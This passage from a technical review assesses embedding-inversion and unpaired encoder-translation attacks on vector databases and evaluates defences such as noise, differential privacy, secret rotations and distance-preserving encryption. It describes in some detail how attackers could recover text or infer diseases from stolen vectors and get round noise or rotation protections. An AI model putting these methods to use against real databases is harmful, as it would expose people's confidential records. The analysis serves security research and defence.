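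The biggest limitation is that the texts on both sides came from one corpus, as they did for vec2vec. This is ideal for matching clusters, because both sides cover the same subjects in almost the same proportions. Dar didn't try his maps on tweets or patient records, where vec2vec's accuracy dropped, and he didn't recover any text.

### What the lower cost changes

Vec2vec takes days of computing, which gave some protection to databases that weren't worth that effort. Mini-vec2vec runs on a free online notebook, and Dar warns that quick, reliable alignment could make data easier to leak. Mini-vec2vec also worked with about 26,000 vectors per encoder, roughly half the number of source vectors that vec2vec needed to do well. Dar didn't look for the smallest number that would work, so fewer may be enough.

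Because each run takes about ten minutes, an attacker could also do nearly 300 in two days, enough to try many different settings, target encoders and collections of text. They might be able to tell which runs had worked by comparing the results. Dar's runs started from quite different first maps but converged to almost identical accuracy, so if several independent runs produce the same W, it is probably right. Nobody has tested this check, and it could fail if all the runs made the same mistake.

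For any two of these five encoders, a single matrix is enough to translate between their spaces. The spaces differ mostly by a change of coordinates, so an organisation that relies on keeping its encoder secret is assuming that nobody will work out that change.

### Repeating and improving the method

In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on Natural Questions with 250,000 passages per encoder. They ran each method five times and averaged all the runs, because an attacker without pairs can't pick the best one. They also tested their own method, GeoWarP, which builds on mini-vec2vec. The table gives the mean rank among 8,192 candidates for five of the ten directions they tried.

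| Direction | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec | GeoWarP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 3,335 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| GTR to E5 | 4,000 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| GTR to GTE | 4,333 | 20.6 | 1.1 |
| GTE to E5 (both BERT) | 2,345 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Stella to GTE (both BERT) | 1,143 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The comparison reproduced mini-vec2vec's results, including its weakness on GTR to GTE, where the mean rank varied widely between runs. Vec2vec did far worse than in Jha and colleagues' tests. Averaging in the failed runs explains part of this, but vec2vec did badly even on related encoders, for which Jha and colleagues saw only one failure in 15 runs. Training on a quarter of the usual data may also have hurt it. The comparison shows that relying on a single vec2vec run is risky, but gives little evidence of how accurate a successful run can be.

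GeoWarP fixes the weak pair mainly by using a better solver for the quadratic assignment problem. Schnaus and colleagues measured the share of wrong candidates that ranked ahead of the right one for GTR and GTE, before any refinement. With 30 clusters, it was 7% using Dar's solver and almost zero using the new one. When they tried to match 1,024 individual vectors instead of clusters, using the vectors' mutual similarities, it was 46% to 53%, no better than chance. The search seems manageable only with a few dozen landmarks, which helps explain why optimal transport methods failed for Jha and colleagues.

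The same team also tested alignment across two different corpora, but between images and text rather than between two text encoders. When the images and captions came from a single collection, an average of 15% of the wrong candidates ranked ahead of the right one. With captions from another collection, this rose to 24%, and most of the increase came from one of the three language models. Different sources therefore don't necessarily prevent alignment. But both collections described photographs, so they were probably much more alike than a hospital's records and Wikipedia. Alignment between images and text is also much coarser than between text encoders, often finding the right kind of scene but seldom the exact caption.

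A few known pairs help a great deal. With up to 20 matching images and captions, GeoWarP's error was 14 to 28 times lower than the best competing method's. Most competing methods needed 100 to 500 pairs to match what GeoWarP achieved with none. If this carries over to text encoders, an attacker could combine a handful of leaked documents with the unpaired vectors, and would need far fewer than the 1,000 pairs in ALGEN's main experiments.

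Similar methods work on other kinds of data. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports that rotations learned without pairs can translate between embeddings of different people's brain scans. *A Novel Semantic Manifold Alignment Attack against Embedding-to-Embedding Obfuscation in Privacy-Preserving LLMs* (2026) describes an attack on deliberately scrambled token vectors. The attack matches frequent tokens by their mutual distances, then fits an orthogonal map to the whole vocabulary.

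### When there is no single right answer

Matching by similarity can work only if the pattern of similarities is irregular. Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) prove in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* that unpaired data determine the right map if and only if the data have no symmetry, meaning that no rearrangement of the points preserves both their distances and their density.

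They illustrate this with points on a sphere. If the points are spread evenly, every rotation fits equally well. Adding one dense spot rules out most rotations, but the sphere can still turn about the axis through that spot. With a second spot of a different size, away from the axis, the only remaining ambiguity is a reflection, and a third spot can rule that out too. In mini-vec2vec, clusters of different sizes at uneven distances rule out wrong alignments in the same way.

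Almost any irregularity is enough in theory, where the attacker has unlimited data and the encoders agree exactly on distances. In practice, the irregularities must be large enough to show up in a limited sample. The common way of training encoders tends to reduce these irregularities, because it rewards spreading vectors evenly over a sphere. Dar's results show that vectors from the five encoders he tested are still uneven enough.

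Syrota and colleagues also point out that rotation-based methods suit models trained with similar objectives, and that other models can distort distances in ways no rotation can undo. Their method handles some of these cases by measuring distances through the model. This requires access to both models, which researchers may have but an attacker with only stolen vectors does not.

Chen and colleagues' vector-linking experiments suggest that commercial encoders may be harder to align, since the Mistral and OpenAI encoders they tested agreed on short distances but hardly at all on long ones. In a collection of 5.4 million documents, a Procrustes map fitted to 30 known pairs found less than 1% of the matches, while a method based on short distances found 69%. This is weak evidence against a global map because 30 pairs are far too few to fit one in a space with more than a thousand dimensions.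 Mini-vec2vec makes thousands of artificial pairs, and its cluster centres average out some of the disagreement between individual vectors. But neither Dar nor Schnaus and colleagues tested it on a commercial text encoder.

An attacker also can't tell in advance whether two encoders are similar enough. Across 14 combinations of data types, including text, gene activity and galaxy images, Schnaus and colleagues found that agreement between the two similarity tables explained 69% of the variation in GeoWarP's success. Calculating that agreement requires embeddings of the same items in both spaces, and the attacker doesn't have those pairs.

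## What translated vectors give away

A translated vector helps an attacker only if it reveals something about the text behind it. Jha and colleagues tested whether vec2vec's translations do this by guessing attributes of the texts, such as a tweet's topic or a disease in a patient's record, and by trying to recover the texts themselves.

### Choosing labels by similarity

Attribute inference means deducing a property of a text from its embedding without recovering the words. The attacker in these tests needs no labelled examples, only a list of possible labels:

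1. The attacker embeds each label, such as "sports" or "business", with the target encoder.
2. They calculate the cosine similarity between a translated vector and every label.
3. They pick the most similar label, or the k most similar.

This works because encoders tend to put a text near words that describe it. Suppose the imaginary encoder A maps "finance" to (3, −4) and "pets" to (0, 5). A perfect translation of the vector for "Interest rates rose" is (4, −3), which has a cosine of 0.96 with "finance" and −0.6 with "pets". A poor translator might return (5, 0), which has a cosine of 0.80 with the right vector. The attacker still picks the right label, because (5, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 with "finance" and 0 with "pets".

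The score, top-k accuracy, counts a text as a success if at least one of the k chosen labels is correct, so when k is 10, up to nine of the labels can be wrong.

### Tweets and patient records

Jha and colleagues used 800 tweets with 19 possible topics, and 8,192 hospital records with 2,673 possible diseases. The attacker got one guess per tweet and ten per record. The table gives the range of scores, with the average in brackets.

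| | Tweets, one guess | Patient records, ten guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Different backbones, translated | 24–37% (30%) | 9–36% (20%) |
| Different backbones, untranslated | 4–22% (11%) | 3–20% (9%) |
| Same backbone, translated | 26–38% (34%) | 36–90% (53%) |
| Same backbone, untranslated | 16–36% (27%) | 40–98% (66%) |
| Texts and labels from one encoder | 24–34% (29%) | 76–100% (91%) |

The last row gives the method's results on the real vectors, which need no translation. On tweets, translated vectors did just as well, so translation lost nothing that this test could detect. But even with the real vectors, the method found the right topic less than a third of the time. An attacker could probably do better by training a classifier on labelled public tweets, embedded with the target encoder, and applying it to the translated vectors.

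Some translated vectors score higher than the real ones. Tweets translated from GTE to Granite scored 37%, while Granite's own vectors scored 30%. This may be because translation blurs a tweet's details and leaves its topic more prominent, but nobody has tested that explanation.

Diseases were much harder to identify. For a typical pair of encoders with different backbones, an attacker with 100 records would get ten disease names for each. All ten would be wrong for about 80 of the records, and the attacker couldn't tell which 80. In two of the 14 directions, Granite to E5 and GTR to E5, translated vectors did no better than untranslated ones.

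Untranslated vectors from an unrelated encoder score as high as 20%, which is odd because their coordinates mean nothing to the target encoder. They probably all lie in roughly the same direction, so the method picks nearly the same ten diseases for every record, and some of those diseases are common. Jha and colleagues don't report a baseline that always names the ten most common diseases. The records come from critical care, where many patients have conditions such as high blood pressure, so this baseline could easily beat 20%. The attack has no information about which diseases are common, so the improvement from 9% to 20% is still evidence that translated vectors contain medical information. It doesn't show how much an attacker would learn beyond what they could guess about any patient in intensive care.

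Correct guesses of rare diseases would be more convincing. Jha and colleagues mention that the concept "alveolar periostitis" survived translation, even though the term never occurs in the translator's training data. Breaking down accuracy by how common each disease is would show whether this example was typical.

When the two encoders shared a backbone, translation made the disease guesses worse in all six directions. For example, comparing untranslated GTE vectors with labels embedded by E5 gave a correct disease for 63% of records, and translation cut this to 37%. On tweets, translation helped a little in all six directions, so trying the raw vectors first makes the most sense for specialised text.

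The tests don't show why translation reduced accuracy so much more for diseases than for topics. Hospital records are less like the Wikipedia passages used to train the translator than tweets are, and the disease labels are much finer than the topic labels, so either difference could be responsible. A translation error that leaves a tweet closer to "sports" than to "business" may still be large enough to confuse two lung diseases.

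Accurate matching also did not predict accurate disease guesses. The next table compares the two for three translation directions. The middle column shows how often the right vector, out of 8,192, was the closest to the translation of a patient record.

| Direction | Right record nearest | Correct disease in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 60% | 19% |
| Stella to GTR | 56% | 22% |
| Granite to GTE | 8% | 36% |

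Across all 14 directions between unrelated encoders, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.05, so a low matching score doesn't guarantee that the vectors are safe from this kind of inference. The target encoder may partly explain the weak correlation. Without translation, GTE's labels gave a correct disease for every record, while GTR's did so for 88%.

### Recovering emails and tweets

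To recover text, Jha and colleagues ran ZSinvert on the translated vectors, querying the target encoder instead of the victim's. They tested it on 50 Enron emails and 50 tweets, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original. For the most successful pairs of encoders, GPT-4o flagged leaks in 80% of the email reconstructions and 67% of the tweet reconstructions.

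These figures are less precise than they look. If the true rate for a pair was fixed, 40 successes out of 50 would be consistent with a rate from about 67% to 89%. The best of several noisy results also tends to be higher than the true rate. The reported 67% is slightly puzzling, because 50 yes-or-no answers can give 66% or 68% but nothing in between.

The table shows three of the published examples.

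| Original email | Reconstruction |
|---|---|
| "Enron Bashing on Frontline" (subject line) | "Some emails discussing NROn Employee/s Complaint To the Public" |
| "Trades for 3/1/02" (subject line), addressed to John | "future transactions may await John G" |
| "The following expense report is ready for approval" | "The upcoming expense statement from YYYY MM Dec" |

The first reconstruction gets the company's name almost right and shows that someone is publicly criticising it, but misses the television programme. The second has the recipient's first name and the general subject, but not the date. The third is clearly about an expense report, with an unfilled template where a date might go. According to Jha and colleagues, other reconstructions revealed promotions, financial information, outages and lunch orders.

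This is far from the recovery possible with a known encoder, where Elaasar and Lopes reconstructed 47.4% of short health-related texts exactly. Jha and colleagues give no exact-match or word-overlap scores for translated vectors, so the size of the gap is unknown. They call the reconstructions imperfect and leave it to others to develop inversion methods designed for translated vectors.

### What a "yes" from the judge means

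There is a good argument for a lenient measure. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone who breaks into a vector database doesn't need to recover every word. The main danger is that they learn something confidential, and even a garbled sentence can reveal a merger or a dismissal.

But the leakage question sets no minimum, so a first name counts as much as a full account of a trade. In Zhang and colleagues' test on untranslated emails, the leakage rates of 82% to 92% didn't rise with the number of words recovered. Contriever's token F1 of 64 was about three times GTE-Qwen's, yet its leakage rate was lower. The measure is too insensitive to show how much information translation loses, even though the 80% rate for translated emails is close to the rates for untranslated ones. The disease test, where each guess is either right or wrong, points to a heavy loss.

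The judge, GPT-4o, also has an advantage over the attacker because it has the original text. It can check "John" and "transactions" against the email about trades, while an attacker has only "future transactions may await John G" and must decide which parts to believe.

Most importantly, Jha and colleagues report no control with unrelated text. All 50 emails come from Enron, and many business emails mention meetings, deals or deadlines. An Enron email invented by a language model might therefore overlap with a real one often enough to get some yeses. The researchers could test this by having the judge compare each reconstruction with each of the other 49 emails, which takes only 2,450 questions. If 5% of these mismatched pairs got a yes, the 80% would be strong evidence of leakage. If 60% did, most of the apparent leakage might come from the judge accepting loose matches.

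Chen and colleagues ran a control of this sort when they inverted random vectors with ALGEN. Text recovered from the real vectors of six encoders scored 38 to 46 on ROUGE-L, compared with 7 for random vectors.

Names need a stricter test, because a language model can guess plausible ones. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* suggests one. The researchers used a language model to replace names in sentences, for instance changing a birthplace from Heidenheim to Munich, and compared the probabilities that an inversion model assigned to the real and altered versions. They removed the names before embedding the sentences because they were looking for leaks from the encoder's training data. The same comparison on translated embeddings of complete emails, names included, could show whether the translated vectors make the real names more probable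 than plausible substitutes.

### Why the right neighbour can come with the wrong words

Vec2vec usually ranks the right vector first among thousands, but the text recovered from its translations is fragmentary. The geometry of the embeddings explains how both can be true.

Let v be the vector that the target encoder would produce for a text, and t the translation, both of length 1. If their cosine is 0.80, which is typical of vec2vec, the angle between them is about 37 degrees. The translation then consists of a correct part and an error:

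t = 0.8v + 0.6e,

where e is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to v. The coefficient 0.6 comes from Pythagoras, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The error is three-quarters as long as the correct part.

Now compare the translation with the vector w of some other text:

t · w = 0.8(v · w) + 0.6(e · w).

The right vector scores 0.8. If the other text has a cosine of 0.7 with the right one, the first term is 0.56. The second term depends on whether the error points towards w. In 768 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine of about ±0.04 with any given vector, so the second term is about ±0.02. The other text therefore scores about 0.56, give or take 0.02, well below 0.8. The right vector would usually outscore thousands of other candidates too.

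The toy example has only two dimensions, so there is no direction in which an error would be harmless. The poor translation (5, 0) is equally close to "The puppy is napping" and "Interest rates rose", with a cosine of 0.80 for both. Real translation errors are only partly random, and some point towards other texts, which is why vec2vec sometimes picks the wrong neighbour.

Matching can still succeed with even larger errors. *SHARD* (2026), a study of how to protect stored vectors, includes an attack on embeddings that their owner has secretly rotated. The attacker estimates the rotation from 100 known pairs. The resulting vectors had an average cosine of only 0.62 with the true ones, an angle of about 52 degrees, yet the right vector ranked first among 10,000 every time. Dar's mini-vec2vec shows the same pattern between real encoders. Translating from E5 to GTR, it ranked the right vector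 first 96% of the time with an average cosine of 0.51, measured after subtracting the average vector.

Recovering the text is harder, because the attacker has to generate candidates instead of choosing from a list that includes the right answer, and small changes in wording hardly change a vector. In the example of vec2text's corrections, a version with the wrong birth date and birthplace had a cosine of 0.99 with the original. If a translated vector had a cosine of 0.80 with the original's true vector, the wrong version would score about 0.79 against it, assuming the translation error favoured neither version. If the error slightly favoured the wrong version, that version would score higher than the original.

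The search makes translation error more damaging. At the setting Zhang and colleagues chose for emails, ZSinvert tries roughly 110,000 texts for each vector and keeps the closest. The original text has a cosine of 1 with an exact vector, so a text that scores higher is usually more like the original. With a translated vector, the original reaches only 0.80, and the search may find wrong texts that score higher because their wording happens to fit the error. The error does much less damage in a matching test, where nobody has selected the wrong candidates for their fit to it. An attacker with a translated vector also can't use a cosine of 1 to confirm that a text is right.

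Text reconstructed from even an exact vector can be wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' email test, reconstructions from GTE averaged a cosine of 0.97 with the target but a token F1 of only 35. Translation error would make many more wordings fit equally well. Part of a translation's cosine also comes from the average vector that all texts share, which carries no information about any particular text.

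A different kind of inversion model might help with some of this. Chen and colleagues' ALGEN lost only 13 ROUGE-L points to translation, partly because using known pairs gave average cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 for OpenAI's encoders, higher than nearly all of vec2vec's. Its decoder may also be less prone to fitting translation error, because it learns from pairs of vectors and texts instead of searching for the closest match.

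### Looking up a document the attacker already has

An attacker may already have copies of some texts in a company's database, such as published articles, standard contracts or emails that leaked years ago. The attacker can embed these copies and check which ones the translated vectors match. A match gives the text word for word, without inversion.

*SHARD* tested this with 500 target paragraphs hidden among 100,000 others. The attacker identified the exact paragraph 54% of the time with 50 known pairs and 99.8% of the time with 100. When the researchers removed the targets from the attacker's collection, the closest remaining paragraph might still reveal a target's subject, but it shared only about 3% of its distinct words with the target. Recovering the rotation perfectly raised this to just 4%.

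The *SHARD* attacker needed known pairs, and the two sets of vectors came from one encoder. Mini-vec2vec's accuracy of 96% to 100% among 8,192 Wikipedia passages suggests that lookup could also work between different encoders without any pairs, at least for general text. Lookup would be unreliable for patient records, where vec2vec averaged 21%. Lookup can be damaging even if a document's contents are already public, because it can confirm that an organisation holds that document.

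### How closely the tests resemble a breach

For their medical test, Jha and colleagues used a translator trained on a million vectors that the source encoder had made from general-knowledge text. A thief with only a medical database wouldn't have those vectors.

The attack's success also depends on how many vectors are stolen. The test used 8,192 patient records. A thief who stole only those vectors from a clinic would probably have too few for the attack to work, since vec2vec's top-1 accuracy was 1% when it trained on 10,000 source vectors. Even mini-vec2vec used about 26,000 vectors per encoder. The disease results therefore better fit a breach at a hosting company that used one encoder for many customers and lost all their vectors at once. The thief could train a translator on all of the vectors and then apply it to the medical ones.

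A large hospital could easily have millions of vectors, since it would split its records into chunks. But nobody has tested a translator trained on one hospital's vectors and a different medical collection held by the attacker.

Other conditions in the tests also favoured the attack. The researchers could use true pairs to pick the best training run, and all the encoders in the attribute tests were small and open. The translator was trained on 64-token passages, whereas a database may store chunks several times as long, each covering more than one subject.

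A real attacker would have some advantages that the tests left out. They would often know whose database it was, which narrows down the likely names and subjects. Someone interested in a single disease could rank all the records by their similarity to its name and inspect only the top few, instead of choosing among 2,673 labels for every record. An attacker could also combine evidence from consecutive chunks of one document and fill gaps using file names or dates stored beside the vectors. Jha and colleagues didn't measure how much any of this would help.

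### Later work and the "lower bound"

Jha and colleagues call their results "but a lower bound" on what translation between encoders can achieve. They expect better translation methods to extract more faithful text, and predict that this will again show that embeddings reveal almost as much as the texts themselves.

Later work supports the claim about translation. Mini-vec2vec and GeoWarP translate more reliably than vec2vec, but neither Dar nor Schnaus and colleagues tried to recover text. Raelijohn and colleagues compared six inversion attacks in 2026, and each requires either queries to the victim's encoder or leaked pairs. The 80% and 67% results from 2025 therefore remain the main published evidence on recovering text from vectors translated without pairs.

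Schnaus and colleagues extracted information in a harder setting, between images and text. They aligned an image model with a language model without any matched pairs, then assigned each image to the category whose name was closest. On a standard set of ten categories, this was right 47% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. They also translated captions into the image model's space and generated pictures from the results. The pictures usually showed the right kind of object or scene but often lacked the details, and using a few known pairs made them sharper. As in the email examples, translation preserved the subject better than the details.

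An inversion model trained to handle imperfect vectors might recover more of the text. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* describes one for vectors to which their owner has deliberately added noise. A first network learns to remove the noise, using only noisy vectors for training. Further models then learn to generate text from the cleaned vectors, using examples whose texts are known. An attacker with only translated vectors couldn't make those examples in the same way, because they can't embed known texts with the victim's encoder. They could add artificial errors to their own encoder's vectors and train on those, but they would have to guess what translation errors look like.

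Better methods will probably beat these results, but the "lower bound" describes what is possible under the test conditions, not the least that every theft will reveal. With GTR as the source and E5 as the target, the attacker found a correct disease for only 9% of patient records, no better than without translation, even though the translator had a million general-knowledge vectors to learn from.

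## Protections: noise, rotation, encryption and access control

The attacks described so far use vectors exactly as the encoder produced them. An owner could add noise to those vectors, rotate them, encrypt them or restrict access to them. Protecting them is difficult because a database must still find the vectors nearest to a query, and the attacks exploit nearness too. How well a protection works also depends on whether the attacker can query the encoder, has some texts paired with their vectors, or has only the vectors.

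### Adding noise

The simplest protection is to add a small random number to every entry of a vector before storing it. In the notation of Seputis and colleagues, the stored vector is

φ(x) + λε,

where φ(x) is the embedding, ε is a list of random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and λ sets the amount of noise.

Suppose the embedding has 768 numbers and length 1, and λ is 0.01. The squares of the 768 additions sum to about 768 × 0.01² = 0.0768, so the noise has a length of about 0.28. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the embedding, so by Pythagoras the cosine between the noisy vector and the original is

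1 / √(1 + 0.0768) ≈ 0.96.

With λ at 0.1, the noise is nearly three times as long as the embedding, and the cosine falls to 1 / √(1 + 7.68) ≈ 0.34.

Noise harms search less than these cosines suggest. A search score depends only on the stored vector's component in the query's direction, so noise of 0.01 shifts each score by about 0.01, even though it moves the whole vector by 0.28. Noise of 0.1 shifts each score by about 0.1, which is enough to scramble many rankings. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes noise as usable only in very small amounts.

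Small amounts of noise hinder vec2text, because its corrector relies on fine differences between vectors. Such noise hardly affected ZSinvert in its developers' test. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which noise protected single-language embeddings well but multilingual ones less well.

### Removing the noise

*Denoising-Aware Inversion* describes an attack on noisy vectors. The attacker can send any text to the encoder but always gets a noisy vector back. The noise interferes with vec2text, which compares the stolen vector with the embedding of its latest guess. Each vector has its own noise, so their difference contains noise of length √2 × 0.28 ≈ 0.39 even when the guess is correct.

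The attacker needs to know how strong the noise is, and can find out by sending the same text ten times and measuring how much the answers vary. That gives λ to within about 1%. The attack then has four stages:

1. A small network learns to remove noise, using only noisy vectors as examples.
2. Vec2text's first model learns to generate text from the cleaned vectors.
3. The attacker trains the two networks together, so that the cleaning preserves whatever helps to recover text.
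4. The corrector learns to improve guesses, with both the stolen vector and the guess's embedding cleaned first.

The first stage looks impossible, because the network has no clean vectors to aim for. It relies on Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula from statistics that gives a denoiser's average squared error without the clean vector:

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ².

Here y is the noisy vector, h(y) is the cleaned one, σ is the noise per number and d is how many numbers the vector has. The divergence, div h(y), measures how closely the output follows small changes in the input. If a network returned y unchanged, the first term would be 0 and the divergence would be d, so the formula would give 2dσ² − dσ² = dσ², which is the noise still in the vector. Training adjusts the network to lower this value.

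The table shows results for texts of up to 32 tokens with noise of 0.01.

| Attack | GTR: BLEU | GTR: token F1 | GTE: BLEU | GTE: token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text on clean vectors | 63 | 87 | 44 | 76 |
| Vec2text trained on clean vectors | 13 | 50 | 8 | 32 |
| Vec2text trained on noisy vectors | 19 | 58 | 12 | 40 |
| Denoising attack | 49 | 77 | 32 | 63 |
| ZSinvert | 1 | 15 | 1 | 12 |

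The denoising attack recovered most of the reconstruction quality lost to noise. With GTR, it also remained effective at noise levels other than the 0.01 used in training, with a BLEU score of 49 at 0.005 and 40 at 0.02. On medical exam questions, which it had not trained on, it scored 49 BLEU, compared with 67 for clean vectors.

The first network removed only 24% of the squared error for GTE, raising the average cosine with the clean vectors from 0.966 to 0.973. Much of the gain must come from training the later stages on vectors that still contain some error. GTR's noisy vectors started at a cosine of 0.918, lower than the value calculated above, so the attack on GTR overcame more distortion than would be expected from the noise level.

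ZSinvert's F1 of 15 is hard to reconcile with the 54 that its developers measured for GTR at the same noise level. The two teams used different texts, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The lower score comes from a rival team's rerun, which may not have used the method at its best. The comparison between the versions of vec2text is more reliable because they share the same design and data.

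Noise of this size therefore stops someone who downloads a ready-made vec2text model, but not someone who can query the encoder and adapts the attack. The attack is even easier if the owner used a public encoder and added the noise afterwards, because the attacker can embed any text cleanly and add the noise themselves. An attacker with only the stolen vectors could complete the first stage but not the other three.

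Small noise seems unlikely to stop unpaired translation, though this inference rests on arithmetic rather than an experiment. Mini-vec2vec's first landmarks are each averages of about 1,300 vectors, and averaging that many reduces the noise from a length of 0.28 to about 0.008.

### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy turns noise into a guarantee. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one record, and let M be the random process that publishes their vectors. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

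P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

With ε = 1, no output is more than about 2.7 times as likely under one version of the record as under another, apart from a tiny allowance δ. The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows, so it covers attackers who can query the encoder or have pairs. It weakens each time the owner publishes the same records with fresh noise.

Search quality drops sharply because the noise has to hide any possible change to a record, and two vectors of length 1 can be as far apart as 2. *SHARD* calculated the noise this requires with δ at one in a million, and tested it on eight combinations of encoder and document collection. The next table measures search quality by nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards putting relevant documents near the top. The last column shows how often an attacker with clean vectors for up to 5,000 candidate texts could tell which text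 a noisy vector came from.

| ε | Noise per number | Search quality | Records matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.45 | at most 0.011 | about 0% |
| 512 | 0.072 | 0.017–0.062 | 96–99.5% |
| 32,768 | 0.008 | 0.297–0.675 | 99.5–100% |

At ε = 1, the noise on a vector of 768 numbers is more than 200 times as long as the vector, and search is useless. In the middle row, search is still useless, but the attacker can match nearly every record. This is because good and mediocre answers to a query can differ in score by only a few hundredths, while a text's own vector scores well above the others. No noise level tested gave both usable search and protection against matching.

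By the same formula, the commonly used noise level of 0.01 corresponds to an ε of about 21,000. The factor e^ε then has more than 9,000 digits, so the privacy guarantee is meaningless. Only testing this noise against attacks can show how much protection it gives.

These results cover one simple mechanism, which adds equal noise in every direction. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) lists several others, including methods based on metric differential privacy. This weaker form of differential privacy mainly makes a text hard to distinguish from similar texts, so it permits less noise. It might hide which drug a note mentions without hiding that the note is medical.

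### Rounding, shortening and learned defences

Owners often compress vectors to save space, and compression destroys some information. *SHARD* notes that Seputis and colleagues found vec2text sensitive to simple rounding. But unlike adding noise, rounding a vector always gives the same result. An attacker who can query the encoder can round the embedding of each guess in the same way, and the right text will match the stolen vector exactly.

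Rounding also leaves plenty of room for the text. At one byte per number, a 768-number vector still holds 6,144 bits, while Morris counted 480 for a text of 32 tokens. Product quantisation compresses much further by cutting a vector into pieces and replacing each piece with the number of the closest entry in a shared list. *SHARD* applied it to vectors of 192 numbers. At 48 bytes per vector, the compressed vectors had an average cosine of 0.95 with the originals and kept 67% of each vector's ten nearest neighbours. At 24 bytes, the average cosine was 0.84 and 38% of the neighbours remained, a loss that improves privacy but makes search worse.

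Shortening a vector works in a similar way. The owner keeps the directions in which a collection varies most and discards the others. In *SHARD*, keeping half the directions lowered nDCG by 0 to 5.3 points on a scale of 100, depending on the encoder and the collection. It did much less to stop vec2text. On 32-token texts embedded with GTR, the token F1 was 66 with the full vectors, 54 with half the directions and 33 with a quarter, so the half-length vectors still revealed much of the wording. Each figure comes from only 12 news texts, and the attacker knew which directions the owner had kept.

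Learned defences try to remove the information an attacker needs while keeping the vectors useful for search. *SHARD* describes two, both of which alter the search ranking. EGuard passes vectors through a network trained to reduce the information they share with the text, while EntroGuard perturbs vectors so that an inversion model's output becomes more random. The concept-aware approach adds more noise in some directions than in others, depending on what the owner wants to hide.

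Researchers have tested such defences mainly against trained inversion models. Noise also looked effective until somebody trained the denoising attack on noisy vectors, so a fair test would let the attacker retrain on the defence's own output, which anyone with query access could do. Chen and colleagues call an older learned defence, Song and Raghunathan's adversarial training, ineffective when the attacker treats the encoder as a black box.

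### Keeping the encoder secret

*Transform Before You Query* (2025) proposes STEER, a system that hides a user's query from a search provider. The user embeds the query with a private encoder and converts the result into the space of the provider's encoder. In its security analysis, the paper treats the private encoder and the conversion as an encryption key, and argues that the provider has a negligible chance of guessing the key because there are so many possible encoders and conversions.

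That argument applies only to an attacker who guesses at random, and real attackers use evidence to narrow down the possibilities. Raelijohn and colleagues identified an encoder from a list using only the documents that a search returned, and alignment methods can calculate a conversion without knowing the encoder.

STEER's provider may not need the key, because it receives an approximate vector in the space of an encoder it owns. The analysis assumes that this vector is too inaccurate to invert. But Jha and colleagues also worked with approximate vectors, and GPT-4o found leaks in up to 80% of the emails they reconstructed. STEER may well hide a query's exact wording, but probably not its subject. It also doesn't protect the stored documents.

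### Secret rotations

An owner who uses a public encoder can apply the same secret rotation to every stored vector and every query vector. Search results don't change, because the rotation preserves all pairwise similarities.

The imaginary encoder B is encoder A protected by a quarter turn. An attacker who knows A but not the turn would decode B's vector for the sleeping dog as something else, so a rotation stops anyone who only runs an inversion model on the stolen vectors.

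Rotation doesn't stop an attacker who has matching pairs of original and rotated vectors, because they can recover the rotation by solving the Procrustes problem. With vectors of 192 numbers, *SHARD* recovered the rotation almost exactly from 192 pairs. Fifty pairs were enough to rank the right document first among 10,000 in 72% of cases.

Unpaired translation should also defeat a rotation, because it uses the similarities that a rotation leaves unchanged. The argument is close to a proof for Dar's mini-vec2vec, which makes its artificial pairs from distances and cosines within each space. Rotating all the stolen vectors changes none of these, so given the same random choices, the method would form the same clusters and produce the same translations, with W absorbing the secret rotation. Vec2vec reads the coordinates directly, but its input adapter could learn to undo a rotation.

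Nobody appears to have tested this on rotated text embeddings, and *SHARD* lists unpaired translation among the attacks it did not evaluate. The conclusion therefore rests on how the methods work rather than on experimental results. The attacker would still need tens of thousands of vectors and a reference collection on similar subjects. If they guessed the public encoder correctly, the task should be easier than translating between two encoders, since the spaces would differ only by the rotation.

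The nearest published test concerns scrambled token vectors, which users send to a remote language model in place of readable text. *A Novel Semantic Manifold Alignment Attack against Embedding-to-Embedding Obfuscation in Privacy-Preserving LLMs* used no pairs and recovered text with a ROUGE-L of about 90 or more on two collections. The attack worked equally well when each token's vector was replaced by a random one, because it relies on which vectors occur near each other in the stream, not on their coordinates. The result is therefore a poor guide to vector databases, which store a single vector for each text rather than a stream. The attack's success also depended heavily on the reference collection. It recovered source code with a score of 99 after learning from other code, but only 5 after learning from ordinary web text.

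*Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), which rotates the internal vectors of a language model, acknowledges that an attacker might recover the rotation and then invert the vectors.

*SHARD* proposes using many rotations. The method leaves a short part of each vector unrotated for rough searching, clusters the vectors by that part, and applies a cluster-specific rotation to the rest. Search quality stayed within 0.009 nDCG of the original. An attacker needed 32 randomly scattered pairs to match 90% of records against a single rotation, and 8,192 against 256 rotations. However, an attacker interested in one cluster needs only about 35 pairs from that cluster.

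With no pairs, the secret rotations lowered vec2text's F1 from 67 to 24. Eight pairs from the right cluster raised it to 34 or 56, depending on the length of the unrotated part, which revealed almost as much by itself.

### Encryption that preserves distances

Distance-comparison-preserving encryption (DCPE) combines a secret scale with noise. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Range Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) gives the encrypted form of a vector v as s·v + λᵥ, where s is a secret number and λᵥ is a random vector. Scaling alone gives little protection, because an attacker who knows that the encoder returns vectors of length 1 can undo the scaling by dividing each stolen vector by its length.

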